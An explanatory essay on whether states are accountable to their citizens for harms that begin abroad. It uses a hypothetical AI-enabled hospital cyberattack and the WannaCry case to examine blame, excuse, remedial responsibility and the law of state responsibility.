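# Accountability of States for Transnational Outcomes They Cannot Control, and the Case of Frontier AI

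## What it means to hold a state to account for something that begins abroad

State accountability for transnational outcomes is a topic in political philosophy, international relations and international law. It concerns what a government owes its own people, and what it must answer for, when harm to them starts in another country. Older examples come from trade, finance and climate. A newer one is frontier AI, meaning models at or near the highest current level of capability. A handful of companies train these models, but the models affect people everywhere.

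Suppose a company in state H builds an AI model, and a criminal group in state T uses it to break into the computer systems of hospitals in state M and shut them down. For several days, the hospitals divert ambulances, cancel operations and keep records on paper. M's government never licensed, tested or saw the model. What may M's citizens demand of M?

It seems unfair to hold the shutdown against M, which did nothing to the hospitals. But keeping hospitals open is one of the main reasons people have a government, and M's citizens have no vote in H and little hope of getting compensation from a gang in T.

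Events much like these have already happened, without an AI model. On 12 May 2017, WannaCry, a piece of ransomware (software that locks a computer until the owner pays), hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. The UK's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, in its *Investigation* (2017), reported disruption at at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run public hospitals, and an estimated 19,000 or more cancelled appointments. According to Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017), the attackers used methods stolen from the National Security Agency in the United States. Britain's Foreign Office later attributed the attack to the Lazarus Group, a set of North Korean actors. The United States was therefore roughly in H's position, North Korea in T's and Britain in M's. The comparison is loose in one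 respect, because the stolen methods belonged to an agency of the American state rather than a private company, which gives the American government a larger part than H has.

Hospitals are still a target. In October 2026, a cybersecurity incident led the University of New Mexico Health System to divert ambulances and cancel appointments at more than 30 clinics, the Associated Press reported in *Cybersecurity Issue Forces a Major New Mexico Hospital to Divert Patients* (2026). Days later, McLaughlin reported in *Health intel-sharing group warns industry in wake of cyberattack* (2026) on a warning to health organisations after attacks on cold storage systems, including one at a French blood bank.

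### Cause, blame, repair and answering for it

People tend to argue about four questions at once in a case like this: who caused the harm, who is to blame for it, who must repair it, and who must explain what happened and face a penalty if the explanation is poor. Each question can have a different answer.

Of the people connected to an outcome, the most can be counted among its causes, and fewer can be blamed for it. The group in T caused the shutdown, but the company that supplied the tool, H's government, which let the company release it, and whoever left M's hospital software out of date also contributed. Goodhart (2017) notes in *Interpreting Responsibility Politically* that philosophers typically hold an agent morally responsible for an injustice only when the agent's act or omission led to the bad result and also broke a moral requirement. To blame an agent is to judge that it did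 wrong and had no adequate excuse. An excuse is a fact that removes or lessens blame without making the outcome acceptable, and the standard one is inability. A paramedic who cannot reach a dying patient because a flood destroyed the bridge has an excuse, but the patient's death is still a bad outcome.

Collins reports in *Distributing States' Duties* that philosophers increasingly agree that states are moral agents in their own right, because they have ways of making decisions that are distinct from their members' and can act on what they decide. If so, states can bear duties, including a duty to protect their citizens' moral rights. In the hospital case, M could therefore be at fault because it had ten years to act, even if its health minister took office last week and is innocent.

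Repair is a separate matter. Somebody has to get the hospitals running, and the group in T will not do it. Philosophers use the term "remedial responsibility" for a duty to put a bad situation right, which can fall on an agent who did not cause it. M is the natural candidate because it has the engineers, the ambulances and the budget. But this reasoning risks what Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, call "duty dumping", which is deciding that an institution has a duty just because it has the resources and nobody else is acting. They were writing about international bodies. The objection is weaker against a state's duty to its own citizens, because M not only has the resources but also taxes the patients, makes the rules their hospitals follow and claims their obedience partly in return for protection. It would be a serious objection to assigning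 the duty to a rich neighbour of M's that happens to have good engineers.

The remaining concept is accountability, or answering for what happened. It is a relation in which one party may set standards for another, demand information and impose a sanction for falling short, and Buchanan and Keohane divide it into the same three parts. For M, a standard might be that hospitals install security updates within a fixed time, the information might come from an audit, and the sanction might be a lost election. All three parts are necessary. If M publishes every record of the attack but no parliament, court or auditor may question its ministers, M has been open but not accountable. Bovens insists on this distinction in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*. He also prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions", because audit offices and ombudsmen can expose a failure but usually cannot punish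 it themselves.

*Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005), which lists seven accountability mechanisms, points out that accountability always works after the fact, whereas checks and balances stop an action beforehand. If M required companies to get approval before selling a model there, that would be a check. An inquiry into the shutdown is accountability, although ministers who expect an inquiry may well take more care in advance.

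An inquiry can question people without presuming their guilt, and it can clear them. The National Audit Office examined the British government's conduct over the WannaCry cyberattack, although nobody thought the government had launched it. The office found that the Department of Health had been warned about cyberattacks a year earlier, had no formal way of checking whether hospitals followed its security advice, and had never tested its response plan locally. Inspectors had assessed 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. These failings would not have come to light if the attack's foreign origin had been treated as reason enough not to investigate.

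### How much control is control?

Control is better understood as the ability to bring about, prevent or substantially change an outcome. A state can have more or less of this ability, although the phrase "cannot control" suggests that control is all or nothing. In the hospital case, H could prevent the cause, for example by forbidding the company to release the model until it reliably refuses to help with break-ins. M cannot do that, but it can influence the cause. It might buy AI services only from developers that watch for misuse and cut off customers who attempt it, which would make an attack somewhat less likely but would not rule one out. M can also limit the effects with up-to-date software, backups that attackers cannot reach and an emergency plan that hospital staff have practised.

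The WannaCry ransomware attack gives some idea of how much a state can reduce the harm from events it cannot control. Britain had no control over the Lazarus Group or the theft from the National Security Agency, but it had considerable control over how many hospitals were disrupted. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw on 14 March, two months before the attack. Every infected NHS organisation was running a version of Windows that lacked the fix or was too old for normal support, and properly managed firewalls would have protected them in either case. Amyas Morse, then head of the National Audit Office, concluded that the NHS could have prevented the attack by "following basic IT security best practice".

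The lesson applies only partly to the hospital case. Morse also called WannaCry relatively unsophisticated, and M could do less to prevent harm from an attacker whose AI model finds flaws that nobody has yet fixed. Luck also limited the damage from WannaCry, because a security researcher found a way to switch the ransomware off that same evening, before it could lock more machines. Control can also be divided within a state as well as between states. NHS Digital, the national body that sent hospitals the warnings, had no power to make them act.

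### Making law for conduct abroad, and enforcing it there

Lawyers divide a state's authority over conduct abroad into two powers, the first much broader than the second. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority to make law that applies to people, things and events. Jurisdiction to enforce is the authority to act on that law, by arresting someone, seizing evidence or inspecting a building. Ryngaert's *International jurisdiction law* explains both through the 1927 *Lotus* case, a dispute between France and Turkey before the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice. The court left states "a wide measure of discretion" to apply their laws to conduct outside their territory, but held that a state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless a rule permits it.

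In practice, states claim less lawmaking power than the *Lotus* judges allowed them. They look for a recognised link, such as conduct on their soil, the nationality of the offender or the victim, or a threat to their security. Of these links, states have stretched territory the furthest. Competition authorities have pursued foreign cartels for harming consumers at home, and the EU has made foreign technology companies follow its data protection rules as a condition of access to its market. Such claims have become common, partly because of more movement across borders and more multinational corporations, according to the United Nations' *Extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2014).

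M could pass a statute making it an offence to release, anywhere in the world, an untested model that criminals then use against M's hospitals, and its lawyers would have a respectable argument that the statute was valid. But M could not send inspectors into the company's offices in H, or police officers after the group in T, unless H and T agreed. It could act against whatever the company has inside M, such as a branch, a bank account or paying customers. If the company has nothing there, M needs H's cooperation to enforce the statute. Having no law is therefore a different plea from having no way to enforce one, because only enforcement is outside M's power.

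### Two senses of legitimacy

After a week without hospitals, some of M's citizens may ask not only whether their government did its job badly but whether it should govern at all. The second question is about legitimacy, which has two meanings. A government has normative legitimacy if it actually has the right to rule, and sociological legitimacy if the people it governs widely believe it does. The sociological usage goes back to the sociologist Max Weber. Political scientists also distinguish output legitimacy, which comes from solving problems, from input legitimacy, which comes from people having a say. A government can easily have the right to rule without being believed to have it, or the reverse. If M did everything it could and its citizens turn on it anyway, it still has the right to rule, though they no longer think so. If M neglected hospital security for ten years but persuades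 everyone that only foreigners are to blame, its citizens may go on believing in its right to rule when the failure should have made them doubt it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) describes two views that tie a state's right to rule to protecting its people. For Thomas Hobbes, a sovereign is legitimate as long as it keeps its subjects safe. Bernard Williams thought that a state must provide security and other basic goods, and must also justify how it provides them. M's failure does not seem enough to end its legitimacy, though a very strict reading of either view would suggest otherwise, because a country whose hospitals are down for a week is still far from the disorder that Hobbes feared. Buchanan and Keohane require less for legitimacy than for justice, so people can call an institution flawed and try to reform it without denying its right to exist.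 They were writing about bodies like the World Trade Organization, but the idea applies fairly well to states.

### What frontier AI adds

Decisions taken abroad have long affected people elsewhere. The oil exporters' group OPEC influences what drivers pay for petrol, and the Federal Reserve's interest rates affect borrowers far from Washington, but, as Grant and Keohane observe, being affected does not settle who is entitled to a say. Frontier AI makes this problem sharper because a small number of private companies largely decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it, though Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, adds that states keep formidable powers over markets, infrastructure and the firms themselves. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, write that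 most of the strongest models come from the United States and China, while the risks are worldwide. They add that catching up later is hard because training fixes what a model can do, and every product built on the model inherits it. With climate change, nearly every state has emissions of its own to cut, whereas M may have contributed nothing to the model and have nothing to withhold.

This is why the distinction between host and non-host states matters. A host state is home to a frontier developer, a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability. The main host states are the United States and China. A non-host state, or a bloc such as the EU, has no such company, but its people use the models or feel their effects. Schwab and colleagues say that non-host governments must deal with companies they "cannot license or tax", which is about right for a small country but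 perhaps a little strong for a market the size of the EU's. A state's classification can change. On 30 July 2026, Schwab and colleagues still counted France, home to Mistral AI, and Canada, home to Cohere, as non-hosts because, by outside estimates, neither company had trained a model with enough computing power to reach the frontier. In the hospital case, H is a host state and M is not.

People can agree on every fact of that case and still disagree about what M owes its citizens. Some hold that M's lack of control excuses it, because it is wrong to blame anyone for what they could not have prevented. Others hold that M is still answerable, because its job is to protect its people no matter who endangers them. A third group would hold accountable those who do have control, here the company and the government of H.

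## The case for excusing states: no blame without control

Most people think it unfair to blame someone for what they could not have prevented. Bradley (2024), in *Ought-Implies-Can in Context*, cites an old Latin motto for a closely related thought, *ad impossibilia nemo tenetur*, meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Those who would excuse state M in the hospital case apply the same thought to states. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

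1. A state is to blame for an outcome only if it could have prevented the outcome or substantially changed it.
2. Forces that a state could not have changed produce some of the outcomes within its borders.
3. So the state is not to blame for those outcomes.

Bradley discusses an example from the philosopher David Copp that shows the appeal of this view. A man is drowning, and Aurelia cannot rescue him because sharks would attack her before she reached him. Few people would blame her for his death. M's defenders would say M is in Aurelia's position. M never saw the AI model before the group in T used it, has no authority over the company in H, and cannot arrest anyone in T. Even with wiser ministers and twice the budget, M would have had no say in whether the company released the model.

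M's defenders can add that people blame governments partly to make them behave better, and blame cannot make a government take an option it never had. Mistaken blame can also do harm. Erskine (2010) warns in *Kicking Bodies and Damning Souls* that attempts to punish a state can harm innocent individuals, who in M would include the patients whose operations the hospitals cancelled. These arguments do not excuse a government that could have acted and chose not to.

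### Why a state can be to blame in the first place

M needs an excuse only if it can do wrong. A flood, for example, needs no excuse because it can't be to blame. Collins reported growing agreement among philosophers that states can do wrong, and the political theorist Toni Erskine has spent more than two decades working out which institutions can.

*AI and the future of IR* (Erskine 2024) argues that an institution can be a moral agent if it has five features. It has an identity that is more than the sum of its members' identities, it keeps that identity over time, and it regards itself as a unit. Its decision-making process lets it examine its own reasons and commit to a policy that some or all of its members oppose. It also has the means to carry out its decisions. Most states have these features, as do transnational corporations, so the company in H could also be to blame.

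The test is fairly easy to pass, and Erskine thinks it should be. She borrows the philosopher Onora O'Neill's observation that we treat adults as moral agents even though their understanding, rationality and power to act are all limited. A government therefore cannot escape blame just because it is slow and divided.

Some philosophers reject the idea that states are moral agents. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), followers of Immanuel Kant would call a state a "quasi-moral agent" at best, because it has no inner life or enduring self, though critics find that requirement too strict. Erskine wrote in 2010 that her view was uncommon among philosophers who study the responsibility of groups. By 2024 she described it as increasingly accepted in work on the ethics of international relations.

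Fleming (2017), in *Moral agents and legal persons*, draws an alternative from international law, where a state is a legal person that acts through individuals, much as a client acts through a lawyer. If this is right, inability matters less, because a client can owe compensation for a lawyer's actions even if the client could not have stopped them. But M's officials did not attack the hospitals, so a case against M would still have to rest on something those officials failed to do.

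Erskine's account fits an argument about blame more naturally, and it includes something very like premise 1. An agent is to blame only if it had the particular skills the situation called for and was free to act. In her 2024 article, she lists what can take that freedom away: constraining structures, a lack of resources or power, the intervention of other agents, and forces beyond the agent's control. M can point to at least two of these, since other agents intervened and M had no power over them.

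### Quasi-states, and weak, constrained and delinquent institutions

Erskine first developed the point for states much worse off than M. In *Assigning Responsibilities to Institutional Moral Agents* (Erskine, 2001), she argued that calls to protect the environment or rescue distant strangers mean little unless they are addressed to someone who can respond. An institution can bear a duty only if it can decide and act, and also has the conditions it needs to carry out that particular duty. Some states lack those conditions. She used the political scientist Robert Jackson's term "quasi-states" for states that are sovereign only in name, which other countries recognise but which may lack the money, staff or control over their own territory that some duties require.

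A quasi-state is still a moral agent on this account, and others can blame it for failing in duties it was able to carry out. But Erskine wrote in 2010 that a failed state has disintegrated and no longer has the capacities of a moral agent, so anyone assigning accountability must turn to the individuals and groups who are still acting.

In the same 2010 article, Erskine sorted institutions of all kinds, including rich and well-organised ones, under three labels, which Schwenkenbecher (2011) explains in *How to Punish Collective Agents*, a reply to her. A weak institution is a moral agent, but internal problems make its capacities too limited or unreliable for some duties. A constrained institution faces limits from outside, such as financial demands. A delinquent institution is neither weak nor constrained but still fails in its duty, and Erskine would blame only this kind.

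Lacking power over one foreign industry does not make M a quasi-state, because M still collects taxes, runs hospitals and enforces its laws. Calling every non-host state sovereign only in name where frontier AI is concerned would stretch the term too far. Almost every country also lacks power over the Federal Reserve, and nobody considers them quasi-states for that reason.

Which of the three labels fits M depends on the duty. Schwenkenbecher says explicitly that an institution is delinquent with regard to particular duties, so a state can be constrained for one duty and delinquent for another. M is constrained if the duty is to keep a dangerous model off the market or to arrest the group in T, because H and T govern their own territory. But nothing outside M prevented it from keeping hospital software up to date, and it had the engineers and the budget, so it was delinquent in that duty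 if it left the software out of date.

In a middle case, M's health ministry might have urged the hospitals to install updates but lacked the legal power to require it, as happened to NHS Digital before WannaCry. M would then look weak rather than delinquent. Lacking legal power is a poor excuse in the long run, however, because a state can usually change its own laws.

### Does inability always remove blame?

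Premise 1 looks like a version of the slogan "ought implies can", which philosophers have disputed for decades. Bradley retells a story by the philosopher Peter Vranas that illustrates a well-known difficulty with the slogan. A student promises to hand in a paper by 9 am but goes to the cinema the night before instead of writing it. At 8:57 the student tells the professor that nobody can write a paper in three minutes, so the obligation has lapsed. The professor is unmoved, and most readers agree with the professor. But the student would be right if the slogan held without exception.

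Bradley's solution is that "ought" means different things in different conversations. People use it to guide a decision, state an ideal or assign blame, and inability affects each use differently.

When people use "ought" to guide a decision, it does imply "can". It makes no sense to advise the student at 8:57 to hand in a paper by nine, or to advise M's ministers on the morning of the attack to stop the company from releasing its model.

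When people use "ought" to state an ideal, the statement still holds for those who are unable to meet it. For example, papers ought to be in by nine even if one student has been in a coma for a month, and hospitals ought to stay open no matter who attacks them.

When people use it to assign blame, inability cancels the "ought" unless the agent is to blame for the inability. The student in the coma has an excuse and the student who went to the cinema does not. (In the introduction to the article Bradley words the exception the wrong way round, as if inability excused only people who had brought it on themselves. The hypothesis that Bradley goes on to defend, the examples and the conclusion all have it the right way round.)

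So premise 1 should say that a state is to blame for an outcome only if it could have prevented or substantially changed it, or if it is to blame for being unable to do so. M's defenders therefore have to show both that M lacked control and that this was not M's fault.

The same distinctions help with a reply many of M's citizens would make, that protecting people is what a government is for. The philosopher Richard Feldman calls duties of this kind "role-oughts". He writes that parents ought to take care of their children even if they are unable to. Bradley treats role-oughts as ideals. A teacher ought to explain things clearly, but we would not blame a teacher who had to teach a subject nobody had ever taught them. If Bradley is right, the citizens can truly say that M ought to have protected them while M's health minister truly says that M is not to blame. The two claims are consistent,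 though both sides will probably feel that they conflict. Bradley thinks people in such quarrels are often negotiating over which sense of "ought" to use, and that the negotiation is far from trivial when one of them faces punishment.

The legal philosopher John Gardner separates blame from "ought" more sharply. In *Reasons and Abilities* (2013), he argues that people who fail to do what they ought, in any natural sense of "ought", are not automatically to blame, because they may have an excuse. Someone who offers inability as an excuse has already conceded that they ought to have acted, since nobody needs an excuse for doing what was justified.

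Gardner and Bradley disagree about whether "ought" has a blame sense, but this matters little in M's case. Premise 1 is directly about blame, so it could be true even if "ought implies can" is false. Gardner's point does make the excuse less attractive, because a government that says "we could not have stopped this" has admitted that stopping it was its job.

Gardner also points out that Kant, who is usually credited with "ought implies can", reasoned from duty to ability, whereas people who invoke the principle usually argue that an agent has no duty to do what it cannot do. Kant thought that because people have a duty to do something, they must be able to do it, and that we should estimate their powers from the moral law, not the reverse. This would be absurd if applied literally to M, since a duty to protect hospitals does not give M's inspectors access to the company in H. But it has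 some merit as a way of assessing excuses. A Kantian inquiry into the shutdown would start from M's duty and treat each claim of inability with suspicion.

Some suspicion is necessary in any case, because premise 1 depends heavily on what counts as being unable. Gardner points out that if every obstacle counts, including an agent's reluctance, ignorance, bad temper and competing goals, nobody is ever able to do anything except what they actually do. Every state would then have an excuse for every failure, and none could be blamed. So some obstacles must not count. One of Gardner's examples is cowardice. A coward really is incapable of facing certain dangers, but still has reason to face them, or running away would not be cowardly. Gardner is writing about reasons and leaves excuses aside, but the parallel with states seems close. If M "could not" pay for hospital security because its ministers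 were afraid of raising taxes, M was not unable in the sense that premise 1 needs.

A last objection to premise 1 applies however the inability arose. In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that people can be to blame even when they could not have done otherwise. He imagined someone who does wrong for his own reasons, unaware that another person is standing by to force him if he hesitates. The wrongdoer has no alternative, but this does not affect what he does.

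In a version for M, the health minister receives a detailed warning and throws it away, but the attackers' tool would have beaten any defence M could have put up. M could not have prevented the shutdown, yet it plainly did something wrong. Defenders of premise 1 can answer that M is to blame for ignoring the warning, not for the shutdown. That seems right, and it saves the premise. But it also shows that the excuse may cover little, since a state that is blameless for a disaster can still be to blame for how it behaved beforehand.

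### How much really lies outside a state's control

The conclusion does not follow as stated, because premise 1 is about outcomes and premise 2 is about forces that a state could not have changed. A government cannot change the course of a storm, but it can build sea walls so that fewer people drown. The argument works only if premise 2 means that the state could neither have prevented the outcome nor substantially changed it, which is much harder to show.

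A state with partial control has only a partial excuse. Suppose the attack shut 60 hospitals in M, but would have shut only 20 if they had had up-to-date software and protected backups. M could have prevented 40 of the closures, so its excuse covers only the other 20. The British government was in a similar position over WannaCry.

A state can also have partial control when it can make an outcome less likely but cannot rule it out. Suppose that a rule against buying AI services from careless developers would have cut the chance of an attack in any given year from 10% to 8%. If an attack happens, nobody can say that the rule would have stopped it. It would be unfair to blame M for the shutdown on that basis, but not unfair to blame it for running a risk that it could easily have reduced.

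A state can do some things only by making enormous sacrifices. M could have disconnected every hospital from the internet, so in the strict sense it had control. Erskine is more lenient, since she counts a lack of resources among the things that take away an agent's freedom to act. But having to make a great sacrifice is different from being unable to act, and Gardner's distinction between a justification and an excuse helps to separate the two. In his example, Fred breaks a promise to meet Ted for lunch because he stops to save Ned from drowning in a canal. Fred was able to keep his promise but had a better reason to break it.

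M's decision to keep its hospitals online might be like Fred's. If disconnecting them would have delayed test results and caused more deaths than it prevented, M made the right choice and needs no excuse. If M could have afforded better backups but spent the money on a new stadium, it has neither a justification nor an excuse. So when a minister says "we could not afford it", the claim is usually about priorities, and people can judge it only by looking at what the state bought instead. The exception is a state so poor that it must choose between hospital security and vaccines, where there is very little difference between high cost and inability.

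Joint control is the hardest case for the argument. Suppose the company in H would ignore M alone but would accept outside testing if M and 20 other countries refused to buy from it until it did. Each of the 21 governments can truthfully say that it could not have changed the outcome alone. If we apply the premises to each government separately, all of them are excused for an outcome they could have prevented together.

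Blaming the 21 as a group does not help much. They have no common way of making decisions, so they lack one of the features that Erskine requires of a moral agent. If they had set up an organisation that could make decisions for them, that organisation could be to blame. Schwenkenbecher notes that many people have blamed the UN Security Council in this way over the Rwandan genocide.

Without an organisation, it makes more sense to ask what each government could have done towards a joint refusal. M could have proposed one, or joined when others did. Schwenkenbecher suggests that how much a member of a collective must contribute depends on its power and abilities, its responsibility for the problem or benefit from it, and what it and the others have committed themselves to do. She was writing about people and groups inside a state, but her criteria work reasonably well for states too. A large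 country that blocked the joint refusal because it wanted cheap access to the model would have much more to answer for than a small one that was willing to join. Both have an excuse for the release, since neither could have prevented it alone, but only the small country also has an excuse for its own conduct.

### What the excuse does not remove

Suppose M's defenders are right that the hospitals were well run, that the attack would have got past any defence M could afford, and that M was not at fault for its lack of control. Then M is not to blame for the shutdown, but it may still owe its citizens something.

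M may still have to explain itself. Whether it could have changed the outcome is a question of fact, and its own ministries hold much of the evidence. Until someone examines that evidence, citizens cannot tell whether the government was unlucky or negligent, so M's defenders have good reason to want an inquiry. Gardner remarks that daffodils pursue the light but owe nobody a justification or an excuse, because they cannot respond to reasons. On Erskine's account, states can respond to reasons, so M cannot claim the same exemption.

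An inquiry might also find individuals at fault. Schwenkenbecher argues that a state's duties imply duties for the people in it, and that those with the most power have the largest duties. An official who hid a warning from colleagues could be to blame for that, even if M as a whole could not have kept the hospitals open.

M may also have to prepare for the next attack, and Gardner's paper gives M's citizens an argument for this. He considers wheelchair users who cannot travel by bus because the doors are too narrow. They have reason to lobby for better buses, and the obvious explanation is that they already have reason to travel by bus, even though they can't. Copp had objected that reasons nobody can act on are pointless. Gardner replies that a reason to do something is not always a reason to try to do it. Wheelchair users have reason to get the doors widened, even though they have no reason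 to push at doors they can't fit through.

M's position is similar. There is no point in sending inspectors to H if H will turn them back at the border, but M has reason to acquire the access it lacks, perhaps through an agreement with H, a testing clause in its purchasing contracts, or a staff of engineers who can examine a model once it is on sale. Gardner claims only that people in this position have reasons, which are weaker than duties, and he leaves duties for another occasion. An argument that M owes these preparations to its citizens would also have to explain what a state takes on when it governs people.

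Finally, M's innocence does not settle who has the remedial responsibility for getting the hospitals running again.

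## The case for holding states answerable anyway

Even if M is blameless, its hospitals are still shut and somebody has to reopen them. In *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007), the political theorist David Miller gives an account of who should. He separates responsibility for an outcome from responsibility for remedying it, and thinks an agent can have the second without the first.

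Dzah (2017), in *Collective Remedial Responsibility and Historical Injustice*, distinguishes outcome responsibility from remedial responsibility. Agents have outcome responsibility for the results of their conduct that a reasonable person would have foreseen, whether or not they intended those results or did anything wrong. A shop that sells better goods than its rival across the street has outcome responsibility for the rival's losses, but nobody thinks it owes compensation. To assign remedial responsibility, we start from a bad situation and ask who has a special obligation to put it right.

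Dzah gives the example of children whose parents have gone out to lunch. Joe, who is six, covers the living room with toy soldiers while Jane, who is 15, listens to music in the front yard. Joe made the mess, but if the parents had left Jane in charge, they could fairly tell her to clear it up. Those who hold M answerable think M is in Jane's position.

### Why the repair falls to M

Miller lists six connections that can give an agent remedial responsibility for a bad situation. The agent may have caused the situation, be responsible for it as an outcome, be morally to blame for it, or have benefited from it. The agent may also have the capacity to put it right, or belong to the same community as the people who are suffering.

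In the hospital case, the group in T is to blame, and the company in H contributed to an outcome it could probably have foreseen. H benefits from the company's success through taxes and jobs. If M's defenders are right, M neither caused the shutdown nor deserves blame for it. At most, M has gained a little, if its businesses use the same model and pay less for it because the company spent so little on safeguards. But M has the means to reopen the hospitals and, unlike H and the company, it shares a political community with the patients.

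Miller gives no connection priority over the others. Dzah, following the philosopher Thom Brooks, objects that capacity must come first, because there is no point in assigning a repair to somebody who cannot carry it out. Dzah would first list every state that could provide the remedy without itself falling below some minimum level, then use the other connections to choose among them. This seems right, and it means inability still matters. A rich M would stay on the list, but a very poor M might not if it could pay for engineers only by closing its vaccination programme.

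If M drops off the list, its patients are less likely to be protected. Miller (2007), in *The Responsibility to Protect Human Rights*, argues that all human beings share a responsibility to protect basic rights, but that each state has the first responsibility for its own people, because its claim to sovereignty rests partly on its ability to protect them. When a state can't or won't do so, the responsibility passes to outsiders, who tend not to take it up. Miller compares them to passers-by who see a man collapse in the street. Studies have found that someone in his position is more likely to get help when there is one passer-by than when there is a group of six.

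Outsiders could agree on a rule for choosing a rescuer, such as the nearest state, the most capable one, or the one with historic ties to the victims. But these rules often point to different states, and any state may refuse if helping would demand too much of it. Miller calls the result a "protection gap", in which people have a legitimate claim to protection but nobody can be made to provide it. He was thinking of famines and massacres, which are far worse than a week without hospitals. The argument still gives M's citizens a good reason not to excuse their own government too quickly, because they would then depend on outside states, none of which is clearly responsible for helping them.

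Collins adds that the sources of a duty can combine, so sources that are each too weak to create a duty may be strong enough together. In one of her examples, a mountaineer is hurt and someone must help him down. If the injury is serious, the strongest member of the team should probably go, and if it is slight, perhaps his closest friend should. But if the teammate who caused the injury is also his sister and an excellent climber, each of these facts is a reason for her to go.

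The worry about "duty dumping" therefore applies less to M than to a rich neighbour with good engineers, which also has capacity but lacks M's ties to the patients and authority over their hospitals.

Collins also suggests that the sources may differ in how much sacrifice they can justify. An agent who is to blame might have to make a large sacrifice, while one who is merely capable might not. If so, M's excuse still matters. M owes the repair even if it is blameless, but it would have to sacrifice more to provide it if it had been negligent.

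But M's money comes from its citizens, some of whom were patients in the hospitals that closed. It's a little odd to hold a state answerable to people who then pay the bill. Collins proposes that how a group divides the burden of a duty should depend on why it has the duty. If some teenagers pass a child trapped under a fallen bookcase, each should lift as hard as they can. If they dropped the bookcase on the child because one of them, Tim, was chatting and lost his footing, Tim should pay the medical bill. By the same reasoning, M's taxpayers should fund repairs according to their means when no one is at fault, but a contractor that neglected the hospitals' backups should pay for its share of the damage.

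### What M can owe without being at fault

M has a duty to protect because it governs, not because it did anything wrong, so it had the duty before the attack and will have it afterwards. During the shutdown, M must find beds elsewhere, move the patients most at risk and warn hospitals that have not yet been attacked.

M owes its citizens an explanation, much as Jane owes one to her parents. Jane's parents left her in charge, so they can ask her what happened to the living room. She has to answer, though "Joe did it while I was outside" may be a complete answer. M's citizens put M in charge of hospitals, so they can ask what it knew and what it did.

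Repair can also include money. Britain has paid compensation to victims of violent crime since 1964, although the state did not assault anybody.

The political theorist Iris Marion Young goes further and argues that even victims can share responsibility for changing an unjust system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Justice*, she set aside fault and asked what each participant could do now, given its power, privilege, interest in change and ability to organise with others. In her main example, sweatshop clothing, workers may have a responsibility to speak out, though not one that demands extraordinary sacrifice. M is also a victim in a way, and it has a stronger interest than almost anyone in making the next attack less likely.

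A critic could agree with all of this and still call it assistance rather than accountability. A foreign charity that sends engineers to M's hospitals is helping, but nobody would say that it is answering for the attack. *Economic Misery, Ecological Unsustainability, and the Remedial Responsibility of the Global Affluent* (Iwaki 2024) clarifies the objection by contrasting two ways of reasoning. Under "reparatory" reasoning, those who contributed to a harm or gained from it must compensate the victims in proportion. "Remedial" reasoning starts from a problem that must not continue, and the job of fixing it may fall to someone just because they are capable. Only reparatory reasoning seems to hold anybody to account for the harm.

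Brooks, in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, similarly objects that under Miller's theory states can cause suffering, be to blame for it and still not have to remedy it. If M pays for everything, the company keeps its revenue, H keeps the taxes, and only M is held answerable, although it did nothing wrong.

The reply is that accountability, unlike assistance, gives people recourse when help does not arrive. When Britain began compensating victims of crime, the government described the payments as *ex gratia*, made out of kindness and without admitting any debt. In 1995 Parliament put the scheme into law and gave victims a right to apply and to appeal. The state was no more to blame for assaults after 1995 than before, but victims could now hold it to a standard. Similarly, the charity's engineers are free to stop work, but if M's health minister stops, M's citizens can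 demand reasons and vote the government out.

So M can be accountable for how well it protects, explains and repairs without being accountable for the attack. Brooks is right that this does not hold the company or H accountable, but M's repair need not cancel what they owe, and M can try to recover the money from them. The reply succeeds, but it gives up part of what many citizens want, because they have no failure left to punish if M responds quickly and explains itself honestly. Some philosophers would let citizens hold M responsible for more. Adams (2014) argues in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes* that fault is only one way to become responsible for a bad outcome.

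### Whose conduct was it?

International lawyers have long dealt with the plea "it was beyond our control". They usually start from the *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. The text is not a treaty, but courts rely on it heavily. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when an action or omission attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. The article does not mention fault, and whether fault matters depends on the obligation.

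Attribution means treating somebody's conduct as the state's own. It covers what soldiers, police officers and ministries do in their official roles. It generally covers the conduct of private people only if they act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts their conduct as its own.

The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, applies strict tests of control before holding a state responsible for a non-state group's wrongs. The state must have had effective control of the operation in which the wrong occurred, or the group must have depended on the state so completely that it was in effect part of it. Varga (2020), in *Establishing state responsibility in the absence of effective government*, doubts that any state will ever meet either test. A government can pay a friendly armed group to commit wrongs on its behalf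 and keep enough distance to deny responsibility. Human rights courts in Europe and the Americas have used looser tests. Varga would keep these for now, but only for wrongs that could not have happened without the state's contribution.

The attack isn't attributable to M under any of these tests, and the model's release probably isn't attributable to H. H could have forbidden the release, so in one sense its permission was necessary, but Varga's examples are states that created or sustained armed groups. Varga also notes that the Inter-American Court has never attributed private conduct to a state solely because the state failed to act. The legal case against either state therefore has to be about that state's own omissions.

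### When impossibility is a defence

The law does excuse a state for *force majeure*. Under Article 23 of the Commission's text, this applies when a state breaks an obligation because an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond its control, made it materially impossible to comply.

It is hard to show that performing an obligation was "materially impossible". After French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in New Zealand in 1985, France agreed to keep two of them on a Pacific atoll for three years but brought them home early. It pleaded force majeure, among other defences. The arbitrators rejected that plea in 1990 because an obligation that has become difficult or burdensome is not impossible to perform. A plea by M that hospital security had become too expensive would fail for the same reason.

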